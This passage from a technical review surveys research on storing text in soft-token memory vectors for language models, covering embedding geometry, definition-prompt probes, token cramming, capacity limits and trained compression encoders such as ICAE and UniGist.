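| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

One clear violation is enough to reject a smooth surface for the whole table, but only about one token in a thousand produced one, and the test is inconclusive for the rest. The estimated dimensions are perhaps better evidence. In Pythia, the middle half of the tokens had dimensions from 2 to 235 at the smaller radius, which is hard to reconcile with a single surface. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) also reports that the dimension varies from token to token, and that tokens with a low dimension often have neighbors with related meanings.

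Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a surface with very strong curvature could be mistaken for an irregular one. They expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they derive this from a theorem about generic models and did not measure any answers. For memory vectors, the result means that a given distance from the nearest token may be a small step in one part of the space and a large one in another, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which vectors a model can use.

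### Asking a model to define a point in space

Watkins tested the vectors more directly by prompting GPT-J to define them. Each trial put a random point at a chosen distance from the mean embedding in place of a word's embedding in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", and the model completed the sentence. Watkins tested 100 points at each of 112 distances, from 0.018 to about 22,000. By the estimate above, the points at all but about ten of those distances lie outside the hull.

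GPT-J defined the mean embedding as "a person who is not a member of a group". Out to a distance of 1 from the mean, where the real tokens are, the definitions mainly concerned group membership, authority, states of being and the ability to do something. Further out, they turned to religious orders, royal families, holes and small round objects. They were most varied between distances of 5 and 10, and beyond about 500 nearly all of them concerned group membership again. Watkins interpreted this pattern as a crude ontology arranged in layers around the mean, but had no explanation for it.

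In 2024 Watkins extended the experiment to fifteen other base models (models not trained as chat assistants), including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OpenLLaMA. Group membership was again the most common theme. Eight of the sixteen models produced, word for word, the same definition of a person who does not belong to the Mormon church.

Random points at the distance of ordinary tokens were no more informative. Of 1,000 such points in GPT-J, 62.9% produced definitions about membership, and three other themes accounted for nearly all the rest. Hardly any of the definitions were as specific as that of an ordinary noun.

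### Default answers

These definitions may not describe the vectors at all. When Watkins asked GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no inserted vector, it answered "A person who is a member of a group." The base version of GPT-4 gave answers about people outside the clergy and small round objects when given the same prompt. The recurring themes may therefore be default answers that a model gives when a prompt asks for a definition but contains nothing to define.

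Changes to the wording of the prompt support this reading. At a distance of 0.1 from the mean, where the first prompt had produced group membership, a prompt beginning "According to the dictionary" made GPT-J answer "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time. *Mapping the semantic void* reports in its appendix that 95% of the answers were "'to be' or 'to have'" when the prompt named the Oxford English Dictionary instead. A definition that came from the vector ought to stay the same after such a small change.

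The themes shift with distance and different points produce different definitions, so the vectors evidently have some influence on the answer, and defaults do not explain everything. But a meaningless input can also make a model switch from one stock phrase to another, so this influence is weak evidence that the vectors carry meaning.

Several readers thought that the model's normalisation layers were responsible. Jacob Drori, commenting on *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), gave the most detailed version, which Drori had not tested:

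1. An early attention step adds a marker to the inserted vector, identifying its position as the item to define.
2. A later attention step looks for this marker and copies information from the position that has it.
3. The marker stays about the same size however long the inserted vector is, so normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing when the vector is very long.
4. The later step finds no item to define, and the model falls back on a generic answer.

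When we add a marker of length 1 to a perpendicular vector of length 2, the marker is 45% as long as the sum. If the vector instead has length 500, the marker is 0.2% as long as the sum.

Watkins first called this the best explanation so far, but found it less plausible after trying the prompt with empty quotation marks. That prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so normalisation has nothing unusual to distort, yet the model still gives the same kind of definition.

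The reply shows that normalisation is not the source of the stock definitions, but normalisation may still help trigger them. On Drori's account, a very long vector leaves the model with nothing to define, just as the empty quotation marks do. A different cause seems likely for vectors close to the mean. A vector at a distance of 0.1 differs from the mean by only about 6% of its length, so it contains little for the model to recognise.

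### Broccoli at a hundred times the distance

Some vectors outside the hull produce specific definitions instead of a default answer. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins drew a line from the mean through the embedding of "broccoli" and asked GPT-J to define points along it. GPT-J described a vegetable, or at least the right group of plants, at every tested distance from about 0.53 to 145. Just below that range, it defined the vector as a member of the British Royal Family. Other words also kept their meaning far beyond the usual distance, "transistor" to about 126 and "trumpet" to about 227.

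The point at distance 100 is roughly 100 times the "broccoli" embedding minus 99 times the mean of the vocabulary. Its large negative weights put it far outside the hull, but the model can still interpret it well enough. Random points at the same distances mostly produced the recurring themes. Direction therefore matters much more than whether a vector is a mixture, at least for vectors built from a known word.

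### What counts as carrying meaning

This contrast suggests a test for both mixtures and other soft tokens. A vector carries meaning for a model if changing the vector changes the model's behaviour in a specific, repeatable way that a random vector of equal length does not.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) prompted models for their associations with a set of words on scales such as soft to hard or foolish to wise, then shifted the words' embeddings along the direction for one scale and prompted the models again. Associations on other scales also moved, in proportion to the cosine between each scale's direction and the direction of the shift. A specific change to an embedding may therefore affect related meanings too, but in a predictable pattern.

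A vector's effect should count as repeatable only if it persists when the question is reworded. The definitions near GPT-J's mean did not persist. Repeating the same prompt is not enough, because a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer to the same prompt and vector every time, even if the vector is noise.

Giving the random vector the same length as the vector under test rules out effects that come only from size, but this is not enough in a model like GPT-J. There, a random vector of length 2 lies about 2.6 from the mean embedding, whereas real tokens lie about 1 from it. A fairer comparison adds a random offset to the mean, with the same length as the tested vector's offset from the mean.

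Watkins later came close to this comparison in Gemma 2B. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024) uses the definition prompt on directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into learned features. Watkins added each direction to the mean embedding, scaled so that the result was about as far from the mean as a real token is. A feature for mental images and insights produced relevant definitions, while one for brief remarks produced only partly relevant ones. These are selected examples, and some needed a different scale, but they show that the prompt can elicit more than default answers when the vector has a usable direction.

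Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, found that the same direction yielded contradictory explanations when they inserted it at too small a size and generic ones when it was too large. Failing the test at one size therefore doesn't prove that a vector is empty, and neither does failing it in one form. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, took vectors from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed requests about known topics. When they inserted these vectors at the input unchanged in direction, the model's descriptions identified the right topic 0.04% of the time. A small trained transformation raised this to 82.9%, which shows that the vectors already contained the information, but not in a form the model could use as input.

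Trained soft prompts do well on the test. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, one prompt scored 78% after 40 training updates, up from 2% for the random vectors it started from. A soft prompt for mathematics also recognisably changed the model's text. After stating a result, the model became more likely to write "But" or "Check" and re-examine the result, whereas before it had tended to move on with "Thus".

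A random vector is too weak a baseline for testing a stored memory. Pepper and colleagues found that adding one constant vector to every input accounted for about 85% of the improvement in their model's predictions. A memory vector could likewise beat random noise by prompting the right kind of answer, without holding anything about the document it came from. A stricter test compares it with a memory of a different document, made by the same method. Swapping the two vectors should change the model's answers from the facts of one document to those of the other.

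## Writing a memory by optimising a vector

Optimisation can store any chosen document in a vector, as long as success can be measured. The simplest measure is whether a frozen model, given the vector, reproduces the document word for word. Kuratov and colleagues developed a procedure based on this measure in 2025, and others now call the procedure token cramming.

### Token cramming step by step

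1. Freeze the model and create a vector $z$ of random numbers, as long as a token embedding.
2. Place $z$ in front of the embeddings of the text $t_1, \dots, t_N$.
3. Run the model over the whole sequence and note the probability it gives to each correct next token.
4. Adjust the numbers in $z$ slightly so that these probabilities rise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model's most likely token is correct at every position, or until 5,000 rounds have passed.
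6. Save $z$.

Step 4 reduces the usual loss for next-token prediction:

$$L(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid z, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. If the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. Cramming minimises the same loss that developers minimise when they first train a language model, but it adjusts only 4,096 numbers to fit a single text, rather than billions of weights to fit a huge collection of texts.

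Every new document needs its own optimisation run. On one A100 graphics processor, 5,000 rounds took about a dozen seconds for small models and short texts, and 10 to 20 minutes for larger models and longer texts.

### How much one vector can hold

If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each, it can distinguish at most $2^{db}$ texts. Picking one token from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ takes $\log_2 |V|$ bits, so the number of arbitrary tokens that one vector can specify has an upper limit:

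$$N \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 4,096 × 16 / 16.97, or about 3,862 tokens.

Ordinary text is easier than arbitrary tokens, because the model can predict much of it without help. After "the United States of", it hardly needs a memory to produce "America". Counting recited tokens therefore credits the vector with some of the model's own knowledge. To separate the two, Kuratov and colleagues measure the information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

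$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(t_i \mid z, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}{p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}$$

For example, if the vector raises the probability of a correct token from 1/8 to 1/2, the model's uncertainty about that token falls from 3 bits to 1, and the token contributes 2 bits to the gain.

They then searched for the longest texts for which a model could predict at least 99% of the tokens, using 50 texts at each length. The table gives the results for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B. The extra-tokens column subtracts the tokens that the model predicts correctly without the vector, and the last column compares the gain with the 65,536 bits in 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers.

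| Text | Longest text | Extra tokens | Information gain | Share of 65,536 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 | 4,866 bits | 7.4% |
| Fan fiction newer than the model | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 | 4,769 bits | 7.3% |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 | 4,541 bits | 6.9% |

The vector holds only half as many tokens of random words as of book text, but almost the same number of bits. The limit is therefore on how surprising the text is, rather than how long it is. Book text carries about 3 bits per token for this model, far below the 17 bits that the upper limit assumes, which is why 1,568 tokens take up only 7% of the space. Individual texts followed the same rule. The vector removed practically all of the model's uncertainty about a text when the total was below the vector's limit, and a roughly constant number of bits when it was above.

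The amount of text that can be stored grows nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise through vectors in its input grows at most linearly with the number of vectors.

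A crammed vector saves space in the context but not on disk. One soft token occupies one position and 131 kilobytes of KV cache, while the 1,568 text tokens it replaces would occupy about 206 megabytes. This saving lasts only until the model recites the text, since every recited token gets its own place in the cache. On disk, the vector takes up 8,192 bytes, more than the roughly 6,200 bytes of plain text it replaces, and a compression program such as zlib would shrink that text by more than half.

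### Correct predictions, wrong text

The 99% in these results was measured with teacher forcing. When the model predicts the hundredth token, it sees the correct first 99, even if it would have got some of them wrong. A model that uses a memory predicts each token from the ones it has already produced, including any wrong ones.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B on 50 passages from books. With teacher forcing, the model predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly. When it generated the text freely, always choosing the most likely token, only 0.4% of its output matched the passages. It got the first two tokens wrong in all 50 passages, so from there it was continuing a different text.

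In a 1,568-token passage, a 99% threshold allows 15 errors, and one error at the start is enough to ruin the recitation. Errors probably occur there because the first prediction depends on the vector alone, while later predictions can also use the correct text before them. Tarasov and colleagues tried tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss. This reduced the share of passages with a wrong first token from 100% to 28%, but the second token was still wrong in 96%.

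We also can't estimate the free-running score from the teacher-forced one. In another of their runs, teacher-forced accuracy averaged 99.96% and free-running accuracy averaged 40%. Free-running accuracy varied so widely that the model must have reproduced some passages almost completely and others hardly at all.

Another way to avoid accumulating errors is to have the model produce the whole text at once. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, train two vectors, $e$ and $m$, and give the frozen model the sequence

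$$[e, m, m, \dots, m]$$

with as many positions as the text has tokens. The model predicts one token at each position in a single pass. It never receives any of the text, correct or otherwise, so a score of 99% here really does mean that 99% of the output is right. At that threshold, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of book text and 512 tokens of random words.

The method needs two different vectors. With copies of a single vector, Llama-3.2-1B got only 45% of tokens right in texts of two tokens, and 1% in texts of 256. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one vector may carry the content while the other serves a structural purpose, such as giving the attention layers a fixed point to attend to. Generation was on average 279 times faster than generating token by token. The method doesn't save disk space, because even one of the vectors takes up more bytes than 724 tokens of plain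 text. It doesn't save room in the context either, because the copies of $m$ fill one position for every token after the first.

### Adding one token at a time

Tarasov and colleagues' remedy, progressive cramming, requires the model to predict every token correctly rather than 99% of them. It starts with only the first token of the text and optimises the vector until the model predicts that token correctly. It then adds the second token and continues optimising the same vector until the model predicts both. It keeps adding tokens in this way until the model can no longer get every token right within 1,000 rounds for the newest token, or 10,000 rounds in total.

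With Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached an average of 1,438 tokens on 50 book passages, with a standard deviation of 380. The information gain was 4,391 bits, or 6.7% of the vector's space, so the stricter standard reduced capacity only slightly. Some tokens took a few rounds to add and others took hundreds. The number of rounds was moderately correlated (0.59) with how unlikely the token was under the model without the vector, which fits the finding that capacity is limited by information, measured in bits.

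The model reproduced only 68.5% of the text without help, although it should reproduce all of it if every prediction is correct when the earlier tokens are correct. The shortfall comes from rounding. Optimisation stops as soon as the correct token is ahead of its closest rival, even by a tiny margin. The model processes the whole text at once during optimisation but a sequence that grows token by token during generation, so the attention software adds up the same numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding difference can reverse a near-tie, and one wrong token near the start spoils the rest.

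Tarasov and colleagues tested a version that requires a clear lead for every token and focuses the optimisation on tokens that lack one. Free-running recall rose to 100%, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. They prefer to leave the vector unchanged and make generation use the same calculation as optimisation, which recovered most of the lost tokens in their test. The 1,438-token figure therefore depends on controlling the software that runs the model, and about 700 is a safer figure for a vector that must work with ordinary software.

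Shorter texts are much easier to store. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, which amounts to the same procedure. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 of their English and Spanish passages exactly, including sets that averaged 213 and 237 tokens. Storing a 1,000-character passage took about two minutes. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced exactly only one of the 20 English passages of that length.

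A vector in the input also holds less than vectors placed inside the model. When Tarasov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer, Llama-3.1-8B predicted all 8,192 tokens of a text correctly, and the next length they tried exceeded the computer's memory. Together, the per-layer vectors have 32 times as many trainable numbers as a single input vector.

### Many vectors for one text

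Optimising a vector to store the same text twice can produce two quite different vectors. Kuratov and colleagues stored 64-token passages using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, starting from several random vectors for each passage. Very few pairs of vectors for the same passage had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many were no more similar than the vectors of two different passages. The model also made errors at intermediate points on every straight line they tested between two successful vectors.

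Tarasov and colleagues found the same scatter even when every run started from the same vector and only the size of the optimisation steps differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between the directions in which two runs moved from their shared start was 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. In three other models, the averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. The resulting vectors were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point. They were almost equally good, with information gains that differed by less than 2%.

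So two stored vectors that point in different directions may still hold the same text. The duplicates also use up capacity. If every text has $2^k$ vectors that encode it equally well, $k$ of the vector's bits can't be used to tell texts apart, which may account for some of the 93% of capacity that cramming leaves unused.

A given direction also does not seem to stand for the same thing in every vector. For SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues built the vectors of 50 passages from one shared set of 256 directions, which they optimised together with each passage's own coordinates. These vectors stored an average of 742 tokens. When they kept the directions and fitted only new coordinates for 50 other passages, the average fell to 9 tokens, because the directions had been tailored to the first 50. Comparing a crammed vector with the embeddings of known words is therefore unlikely to reveal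 its text.

The vectors for one-step generation are more orderly. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that different solutions for one text were almost always closer together than solutions for different texts. Accuracy still dropped along the straight line between two solutions for the same text, but not along a slightly curved path at most 1.2 times as long. In most of these experiments all texts shared the same $m$, which may have kept the $e$ vectors consistent with one another.

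### Reciting a text and using it

A crammed vector may make a model recite a document without enabling it to answer a question about the document. The loss measures only how well the model recites the text, and it covers nothing after the text's last token. Sastre and Rosá report that they could not get the model to do anything with a memory token except reproduce the stored text, although they expect that further training of the model would change this.

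Tarasov and colleagues measured the problem with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most likely of four endings for a short passage. They crammed each passage into a vector and placed the vector in front of the same passage. Since the full text was still there, adding a vector the model could use should have made almost no difference. But the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8% (guessing would give 25%). On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. These scores cover only passages that the model could predict perfectly from the vector, so failed cramming can't be the cause.

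A memory normally replaces the text. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B did even worse when it had only the vector. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 34.6% on HellaSwag and from 68.7% to 30.9% on ARC-Easy. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it fell from 36.7% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing.

The results were more extreme on MMLU, a test of general knowledge for which the model had to write its answers. The prompt contained five solved examples and then the question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% without any vector and 48.1% with a vector that stored only the examples. With a vector that stored both the examples and the question, it gave no valid answers and scored zero. This would happen if the model started reciting the prompt, which the vector was optimised to make it do. A random vector in the same place lowered the score only to 62.7%, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the drop.

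To find where the damage occurs, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking it in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy to its normal level, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. When they started at the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. The later layers attend heavily to the vector, but blocking any one of them made little difference. Two other models behaved the same way. The model therefore retrieves the text in the same early layers where the vector disrupts other tasks, so blocking attention cannot remove the harm without also removing the memory.

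Another of their experiments suggests that recitation requires little understanding. They replaced all the trained layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones and kept only its embedding matrix and the matching output matrix. Such a model can't understand anything, but a crammed vector still made it predict an average of 148 tokens correctly, compared with 335 for the intact model. The trained layers help, but much of the effect comes from being able to choose the vector's 2,048 numbers to suit whatever the network computes.

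By the test from the previous section, a crammed vector carries meaning only in a narrow sense. Its effect is specific, because swapping it for another document's vector changes which text the model recites, but the effect doesn't carry over to other tasks. A system could get around this by having the model recite the document, removing the vector, and then asking about the recited text. The model would still have to process every token of the document, so a saved text file would do the same job with fewer bytes and no optimisation.

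### Optimising for use

It may be possible to add meaning to a vector without giving up recitation. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried this in Llama-3.2-1B. They pulled $e$, one of the two vectors used for one-step generation, towards a sentence embedding, a separate model's vector representation of a text's meaning. A weak pull left $e$ almost perpendicular to the sentence embedding, and a strong pull spoiled the recitation.

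A looser requirement, that texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, worked better. It was applied by matching the similarities within groups of six texts. Recitation stayed accurate, and the vectors became more orderly and so easier to compare. This is not evidence that the model can answer questions from them.

A more direct approach is to optimise for answers. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small KV cache for each collection of documents, again with a frozen model. When they trained it with plain next-token prediction, the cache memorised the collection perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model answered other kinds of questions badly. This memory sits in the cache of every layer, so the weakness is not limited to vectors in the input. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026)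 adopts their alternative to next-token prediction for the same reason.

In the alternative, called self-study, the model first writes many conversations about the documents, asking and answering its own questions. Optimisation then adjusts the cache until the model's next-token probabilities in these conversations match those it gives with the documents in its context. The cache therefore has to reproduce the documents' effect on what the model writes, rather than their text.

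Caches made this way matched the full text's performance on long-document benchmarks while using 38.6 times less memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that ratio corresponds to about 3,400 bytes per token of the original text, compared with about 5 bytes per token for a crammed vector. The comparison is rough because the two methods place their numbers in different parts of the model, but it shows that a memory that has worked for answering questions is far larger per token than the smallest one that has worked for recitation.

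The other option is to train the model to read vectors produced by optimisation. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss used in cramming but trains the model in advance. During this training, the model repeatedly stores a text in a few vectors, then answers a question from the vectors alone. Training adjusts both the model's weights and the vectors' starting values to improve these answers. Afterwards the weights stay frozen, and storing a new text takes five or fewer rounds of optimisation instead of thousands.

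In a small four-layer model, eight vectors written in five rounds stored 96 pairs of short codes, and the model returned the right partner for a given code 88% of the time. When a model was trained to write the same eight vectors in a single pass, without optimisation, accuracy was 13%. Leaving out the part of the preparation that accounts for how the writing rounds change the vectors reduced accuracy after one round from 99.7% to 12.9%, even with only eight pairs to remember.

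The results on ordinary language are more modest. Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues prepared GPT-2 to answer questions about single sentences, and it gave the exact answer 54.9% of the time from its memory vectors, compared with 64.2% when given the sentence itself. The memory used 32 vectors, only slightly fewer than the average sentence's 40 or so tokens.

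## Writing a memory with a trained encoder

Cramming needs a separate optimisation run for every text, which can take up to 20 minutes. A trained encoder writes each new memory in a single pass. Training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but a developer only has to do it once. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes this approach as predicting the vectors from the text instead of searching for them by optimisation. The fastest encoder described below takes 43 milliseconds per conversation, although it ran on a newer graphics processor than the cramming experiments used.

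### The in-context autoencoder

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, built their encoder from the same model that later reads the memory. Their method, ICAE, works as follows:

1. Copy the language model and attach a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the copy behaves while its original weights stay fixed. The additions come to about 1% of the model's size.
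2. Give the copy a text of up to 512 tokens, followed by 128 placeholder vectors. The placeholders are the same for every text, and their values come from training.
3. Run the copy once. Attention lets each placeholder position collect information from the whole text.
4. Keep the hidden states at the 128 placeholder positions after the last layer, and discard the rest. These are the memory vectors.
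5. Put the memory vectors into the input of the original, frozen model, followed by the user's question.

Hidden states normally make poor inputs, but training adjusts the adapter until its final hidden states work as inputs for the frozen model. Like crammed vectors, these states need not be mixtures of token embeddings.

Training begins with two losses. Let $m$ stand for the memory vectors of a text $w_1, \dots, w_L$, and $a$ for a marker that requests a recitation. The first loss measures how well the frozen model reconstructs the text, and the second how well it continues the text for another $N$ tokens:

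$$L_{\text{AE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid m, a, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=L+1}^{L+N} \log p(w_i \mid m, w_{L+1}, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The first loss, reconstruction, is essentially the cramming loss, except that one set of adapter weights must reduce it for every text. The second rewards vectors that are useful for more than reciting the text. Ge and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two, which worked best when reconstruction had 40 to 60% of the weight. Training passes the error signal back through the frozen model but updates only the adapter and the placeholders.

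The next stage is instruction tuning. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts and answers for 20,000 texts, which gave them 240,000 training examples, and trained the encoder until the frozen model produced the right answers from the memory vectors. When GPT-4 compared answers from encoders with and without the earlier training, the encoder that had it won 60.4% of the comparisons and lost 9.5%.

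### Paraphrase instead of recitation

Before instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama version restored texts of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly from its 128 vectors. At 500 tokens, it restored the median text without an error for nearly 60% of its length and got most of the rest right.

Some of the errors were harmless paraphrases. In one restored abstract, "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves", and Ge and colleagues compare such slips to those of human memory. But the finding in the same sentence, that a model's learning from examples resembles fine-tuning, became a claim that the learning "behaves like us to the same extent". A reader with only the restored text could tell that something was wrong but could not recover the original finding.

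ICAE almost completely failed to reconstruct random text. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original that runs from 0 to 100, ordinary 512-token texts scored 99.3 and random ones 0.2. The size of the vectors can't explain the failure, because cramming fits 792 tokens of random words into a single vector, and ICAE had 128 vectors for 512 tokens. The encoder had learned to write little besides ordinary text. By Ge and colleagues' figures, Llama-7B's prediction loss on ordinary text is roughly 3.2 bits per token, so at four tokens per vector, each vector needs to supply only about 13 bits, whereas a crammed vector of the same size supplied 4,866.

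The encoder uses little of the available space, but it produces vectors that a model can use for other tasks. Llama-2-7B-chat gave answers from 128 memory vectors and from the full text of about 512 tokens, and GPT-4 compared them. The full-text answers won 45.4% of the comparisons, the memory answers won 19.6%, and the rest were ties. With 256 vectors, the two were nearly equal, at 22.2% and 22.0%. Answers from the 128 vectors also beat those from a GPT-4 summary of up to 128 tokens, winning 34.1% of the time and losing 17.6%. Crammed vectors, by contrast, made models worse at answering questions even when the full text was present.

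### Gist tokens, AutoCompressors and 500xCompressor

Two other methods from the spring of 2023 preceded ICAE. Mu and colleagues placed one or more extra "gist" tokens after an instruction and blocked later positions from attending to the instruction, so the model had to learn to carry its content in the gist tokens. The system saves the keys and values of these tokens, so the memory is stored in the KV cache and is not a soft token in the input. The method compresses instructions by up to 26 times, but the instructions were short, averaging 26 tokens in the hardest test set.

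*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (2023) introduced AutoCompressors, which process a long document one segment at a time. The model turns each segment into summary vectors and receives them as input along with the next segment. According to the survey *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), the sequence of vectors is often 10 to 100 times shorter than the text.

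500xCompressor later used ICAE's design at much higher compression ratios. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (*FlexComp*, 2026) retrained 500xCompressor with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on six sets of reading questions. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100, was 49.1 with 34 vectors for every 510 tokens of text and 34.6 with a single vector.

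| Method | What training changes | What the system saves | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | The whole model | Keys and values from every layer | Up to 26×, on short instructions |
| AutoCompressors | The model itself | Input vectors | Roughly 10× to 100× |
| ICAE | An adapter and the placeholders | Input vectors | 4× |
| 500xCompressor | An adapter and the placeholders | Representations of the memory tokens | 15× to 510× in Zhao and colleagues' tests |

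The first two methods change the model that reads the memory, so the original model cannot use their memories. ICAE and 500xCompressor leave the reading model unchanged.

The position of the placeholders in the text can matter more than what the system saves from them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained several designs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on seven kinds of long-text task. At 4× compression, with all placeholders at the end of a segment, the average score was 29.3 when the system saved input vectors and 30.9 when it saved keys and values. Spreading the placeholders evenly through the text raised the keys-and-values score to 46.2, compared with 55.6 for the full text. They did not test this spacing with input vectors, because each vector would have needed its own pass.

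*Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect in one pass by letting each placeholder attend only to its own block of text and to earlier placeholders. At 16× compression, this raised average F1 on four sets of questions from 48.8 to 52.0, with the same encoder and the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama reader. The reader scored 66.3 when given the full text and 19.8 when given only the question. With this method, it scored 64.0 at 4× compression and 39.7 at 64×.

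### What the training objective preserves

ICAE needed its reconstruction loss because ordinary language-model training does little to make a model compress a text into one vector. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how little of a text such a vector retains. He froze a language model, took its final hidden state at the last token of a text, and trained a second network to regenerate the text from that vector.

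With 512-token texts, the second network identified 5.0% of the tokens from the vectors of a transformer trained on next-token prediction. It identified 4.7% from the vectors of a transformer with random weights, so training added almost nothing. A larger model and more training data didn't help much either. With vectors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the second network identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3% in 512-token texts.

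An autoencoder, trained to regenerate its input, did far better. At 256 tokens, a transformer autoencoder recovered 95.4% of the text from one vector, and a different architecture called a masked mixer recovered 99.6%. At 512 tokens, the mixer still recovered 91.8%, but the transformer recovered only 43.3%.

The low scores for ordinary models might mean that the second network failed to extract information that was there. Badger checked this by freezing the autoencoders and training new decoders for them. The autoencoders' scores fell from 91.8% to 77.0% for the mixer and from 43.3% to 33.5% for the transformer, but stayed far above 5%. The result also concerns only one vector. A language model reading a text keeps keys and values for every token, so the last position doesn't have to hold everything.

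Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, and training doesn't reward a model for retaining the rest. A memory has to retain them because a later question could be about any of them.

A decoder must learn to use memory vectors, even when they store a passage well. Badger attached frozen autoencoders to new decoders and trained the decoders to copy a 512-token passage from its memory vectors. At each step, a decoder also received the correct earlier tokens of the copy. The vectors contained nearly all of the passage, but they made no difference to this training because the decoders learned to predict from the earlier tokens, which was easier. The decoders began to use the vectors only after a first training stage in which they had to reproduce the passage from the vectors alone.

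Training on copying and next-token prediction together also worked. Small models trained this way got 86.1% of the copied tokens right, compared with 43.7% for models trained only on next-token prediction, and their next-token accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. They got only about half of the copied tokens right when they had to copy without seeing the earlier tokens.

ICAE avoids this staged training by keeping the reader frozen and making the encoder adapt to it, but it uses 128 vectors, while Badger's models use two. A memory can also be useful without supporting exact reconstruction. Of the three methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, SAC, which trains without the reconstruction loss, was the best at answering questions. With 34 vectors per 510 tokens, SAC scored 54.9 and ICAE scored 44.7.

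### Which details disappear first

The shortcut that Badger's decoders took also affects systems that compress long texts in chunks. During training, such a system receives the current chunk as ordinary text and earlier chunks only in compressed form. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model can therefore reduce its loss by attending to nearby uncompressed words, and learns little about storing or retrieving distant details. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* suggested the same about AutoCompressors two years earlier.

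Their evidence comes from a trained model of this kind. Its tokens attended little to anything before the current chunk, even in a task where the answer came earlier. Its predictions were noticeably worse than an uncompressed model's at the start of each chunk, where it had no nearby text to rely on, but about as good towards the end.

UniGist removes the shortcut by treating the whole text alike during training. Each position can attend directly to only the most recent 128 or so tokens, and to everything older only through compressed tokens, one for every four tokens of text. On synthetic recall tasks, which ask for exact items from a long text, UniGist scored 91.3, compared with 23.2 for AutoCompressors and 99.3 for a model given the full text. On questions about retrieved documents, UniGist's lead over AutoCompressors was far smaller, 71.3 to 64.7. UniGist saves keys and values instead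 of input vectors, so its scores don't carry over to soft tokens, but the shortcut does not depend on where the memory is kept.

The 2024 experiments show that a fact unrelated to the surrounding text is among the first to be lost when compression is high. Deng and colleagues hid a sentence stating, for example, a person's "special food" among documents about one subject. At 8× compression, the model recalled the food 50.7% of the time if the sentence was about that subject, and 35.8% if it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At 4× there was no real difference.

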